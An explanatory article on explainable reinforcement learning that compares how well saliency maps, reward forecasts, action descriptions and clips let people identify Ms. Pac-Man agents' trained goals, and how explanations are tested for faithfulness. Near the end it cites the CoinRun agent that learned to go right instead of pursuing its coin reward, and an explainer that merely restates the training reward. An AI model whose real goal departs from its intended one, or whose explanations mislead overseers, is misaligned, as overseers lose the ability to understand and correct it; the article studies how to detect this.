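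### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

In October 2025, Towers and colleagues used goal identification to compare four types of explanation. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents for 10 million steps each, with these rewards:

- "Eat dots" gave 1 point for each dot.
- "Eat energy pills and ghosts" gave 1 point for each energy pill and for each ghost eaten while a pill's effect lasted.
- "Survive" gave half a point for every step the agent stayed alive.
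- "Lose a life" took away half a point for every step the agent stayed alive.

The last goal makes no sense to a human player. The researchers included it because anyone looking for faults in an agent also needs to recognise goals that no person would choose.

They picked 20 moments of play, five from each agent's games, and produced explanations of what all four agents would do at each one. This way, participants couldn't work out the answer from the situation on the screen. The 100 participants, recruited online, first had to pass a test of whether they understood the task. Each then answered four questions about each type of explanation, giving 400 answers per type.

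| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of similar past play | a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Reward forecast | text and a chart of the rewards it expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | a sentence describing its next move | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | a picture of what most influenced its next move | 22.5% | 5 |

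People who guessed would get 25% of answers right on average, and about 5 in 100 of them would get at least three right. People did clearly better than guessing for all four goals only with the clips.

### Why people chose the wrong goals

People who watched the clips identified "eat energy pills and ghosts" most often (69.3% of the time) and "eat dots" least often (40.5%). When shown the dot-eating agent, they chose "eat energy pills and ghosts" about as often as the right answer. The mistake is understandable because an agent heading for an energy pill also eats the dots in its path.

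Reward forecasts helped mainly with "lose a life", which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%. The timing of the forecast rewards was probably also a clue, since an agent trained to survive expects a reward at every step, while one trained to eat energy pills and ghosts expects rewards only occasionally. But to use this clue, people had to work out what pattern of rewards each goal would produce.

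People shown the description of the next action did best on "survive", at 46.5%, but much of this success seems to come from a preference for that answer. They chose "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times, although each was correct 100 times. Someone who always answered "survive" would get every question about the "survive" agent right without learning anything from the explanation. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than die, but they say this needs more research.

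The saliency maps produced a different pattern. For every one of the four goals, the most popular answer was wrong:

| Actual goal | Most popular answer with a saliency map |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive |
| Survive | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Lose a life | Eat dots |

An overall accuracy of 22.5% could easily result from guessing, but guesses would normally be spread more evenly. For the goal "lose a life", 37 of the 100 answers were "eat dots", and no other answer got more than 25. Towers and colleagues think that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from the parts the network uses. If a map highlights the dots, for example, a person may conclude that the agent's goal is to eat them, whatever the network uses them for.

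### Confidence and accuracy

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. This table combines the two lowest and the two highest ratings:

| Explanation | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of similar past play | 38% of 37 | 49% of 92 | 57% of 271 |
| Reward forecast | 35% of 88 | 33% of 132 | 37% of 180 |
| Next action | 33% of 51 | 29% of 129 | 28% of 220 |
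| Saliency map | 18% of 97 | 25% of 115 | 24% of 188 |

People were confident in more than half of their answers, but only 38% of those answers were correct, compared with 35% of all answers. For the clips, confidence did help indicate whether an answer was correct. But when people were given the description of the next action, only 21% of the 48 answers they were very confident about were correct.

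People's overall ratings of the explanations were no better a guide to their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding nearly the same for the clips (3.56) and the next action (3.50), although they were right almost twice as often with the clips. The reward forecasts got the lowest rating, 3.01, but the second-highest accuracy.

Other studies have found similar mismatches. Readers of SySLLM's text summary of an agent with limited vision were more confident than people who watched clips, but not significantly more accurate. Boggess and colleagues found the reverse. Their team summaries helped people answer questions about how the robots coordinated, but people rated them only slightly higher than ordinary diagrams. Praise for an explanation therefore doesn't show that people learned from it. Zhang and colleagues' eight players rated the causal graphs of the current situation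 4.63 out of 5 for understanding and 4.75 for reliability, but the players' correct predictions are better evidence that the graphs helped.

Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings, because these ratings affect whether people will use an explanation. Comparing ratings with accuracy also reveals overconfidence, which could leave people worse off than no explanation would.

### How far the result reaches

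The Ms. Pac-Man study covers one game and one version of each explanation. The two most successful types of explanation were the researchers' own methods. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and that they should have checked whether people were still paying attention later in the survey. The reward forecasts might work better for people who understand reinforcement learning.

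An earlier study had more technical participants and an easier question. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) asked people to use an explanation to decide whether a simplified Pac-Man agent was trained to eat food or to hunt the ghost. One type of explanation grouped states by where the agent was likely to go next and marked the states it was heading for, such as a position next to the ghost. The other gave rules from a decision tree. In the 32 responses analysed, people identified the goal significantly more often with the marked states (p = 0.01). They called fewer than 5% of those explanations unclear, compared with over 25% of the rule-based ones.

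Each question in the Ms. Pac-Man study also concerned a single moment, but people may need to see several to recognise a goal. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* showed people five or eight situations per agent and asked which of two rewards the agent prioritised, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. This study had 127 participants for a driving game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. In both games, people did significantly better if they also saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected.

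The bars clearly helped, although they didn't make people more confident than video summaries did. Towers and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about them when they write that this study, like theirs, found poor performance despite high confidence. But the bars had the advantage of naming the types of reward that the question was about, whereas the forecasts in the later study showed only amounts and times.

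In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed 133 people short videos of three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. People were better at identifying the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy when the videos showed important moments, chosen by the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV method, instead of typical ones. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference.

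The clips may also have succeeded simply because they show the agent playing. The study had no group that watched ordinary video, so it can't show whether choosing a similar past situation helped. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group without explanations, and suggest that a group given a description of the next action can sometimes serve instead. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, that description gives a baseline of 28.7%, but this doesn't show how well people would do after just watching the agent. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) uses a better comparison in a similar test for language models. Participants saw four of a model's responses, either selected by the method or picked at random, and then chose the model's objective from four options.

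### When the training reward is the wrong answer

Goal identification treats the reward an agent was trained on as its goal. That would be a mistake for the CoinRun agent that learned to go right. The official answer would be "get the coin", so a participant who noticed that the agent was trying to go right would be marked wrong.

Researchers can reduce this risk by studying the agents before they test people. In the study with the reward bars, one Ms. Pac-Man agent earned less for a normal pill than for anything else it could eat, but concentrated on normal pills because there were so many. The researchers therefore determined the correct answers from each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games. But the bars showed people the same Q-values, split by type of reward, so the test favoured the bars. It would be fairer to establish the agents' goals independently of the Q-values,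 for example by offering each agent a choice between a normal pill and an energy pill at equal distances.

### Testing what a saliency map seems to show

A study of people's answers can't establish whether the explanation is true. To test that, researchers have to change something the explanation refers to and check whether the agent responds as expected. Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps this way in Breakout and Amidar.

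They began by turning loose interpretations into claims that a test could prove wrong. For each claim, they had to specify what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour results. For Breakout, the claim was that highlighted bricks meant the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and therefore aimed the ball at it. Some published interpretations can't be tested this way. One was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what evidence could count against that.

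Atrey and colleagues tested whether an agent playing Amidar had learned to watch for nearby enemies and avoid them, as suggested by the fact that enemies near the player seemed to be highlighted more strongly. Over 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between the saliency of five enemies and their distance from the player. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also had almost no effect on their saliency.

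When they interfered with the displayed score, they also compared the resulting changes in the maps with the changes in the reward the agent collected. If the maps reflected how the agent used the score, larger changes in one should have gone with larger changes in the other. The correlations were weak, between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

### Misread explanations and false explanations

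When people name the wrong goal, the explanation may be false, or it may be faithful but hard to read. People probably misread the reward forecasts in the Ms. Pac-Man study, since the agent chooses its actions by adding up those same forecasts. A test with people reveals this kind of problem, but changing the game and checking the agent's response wouldn't, because there may be nothing wrong with the forecasts.

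The saliency maps are harder to judge because the participants' answers can't show whether people drew the wrong conclusion from accurate maps or the maps were wrong about what mattered to the network. Towers and colleagues assume the maps were accurate. To check, the researchers would have to move a highlighted ghost, for instance, and see whether the agent changed course.

People can read saliency maps correctly when asked a question the maps are suited to answer. Greydanus and colleagues showed non-experts the Breakout agent that had learned to follow hint pixels. After watching ordinary video, 67.7% thought the agent relied mainly on the ball, but after seeing the saliency maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels. The question was about what the agent looks at, which a map can show more directly than what the agent is trying to achieve.

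A false explanation can also lead people to the right answer. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generates pictures of how the screen would have to change for an agent to act differently. Suppose Pac-Man takes a detour to a pill. If the agent would take the direct route in a picture with the ghost removed, it was probably avoiding the ghost. The researchers fed each picture back to the agent to check whether it chose the other action. They then asked 81 people which object mattered most to each of three agents with different rewards.

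| Explanation | Pictures that changed the action as intended | Mean score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 |
| Older method | 20–28% | 1.18 |
| New method | 46–59% | 1.65 |

The new method helped people significantly, although about half its pictures explained the agent's action incorrectly. The older method's group also scored higher than the group without explanations, contrary to the researchers' prediction that its pictures would mislead people. The pictures may have drawn attention to the right objects even when the change shown wouldn't have altered the agent's move. The researchers could tell how many pictures were wrong only by feeding them back to the agent. People's satisfaction wouldn't have revealed the errors, since those who saw no pictures were significantly more satisfied than those who saw the older method's.

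An explainer that repeated the training reward would be the most misleading. Its explanation for the CoinRun agent would be "the agent is trying to get the coin". Everyone who read this would pass a goal identification test, but moving the coin would show that the explanation is false.

The last measure in Gyevnar and Towers' table compares people's predictions with the agent's behavior. For example, researchers could ask people whether the agent in the grid would still fetch the key if someone removed the door, then remove the door and run the agent. People who misread a faithful explanation would tend to predict wrongly, and so would people who believed a false one. The test also works when an agent's goal differs from its training reward, because the agent's behavior determines the correct answer.
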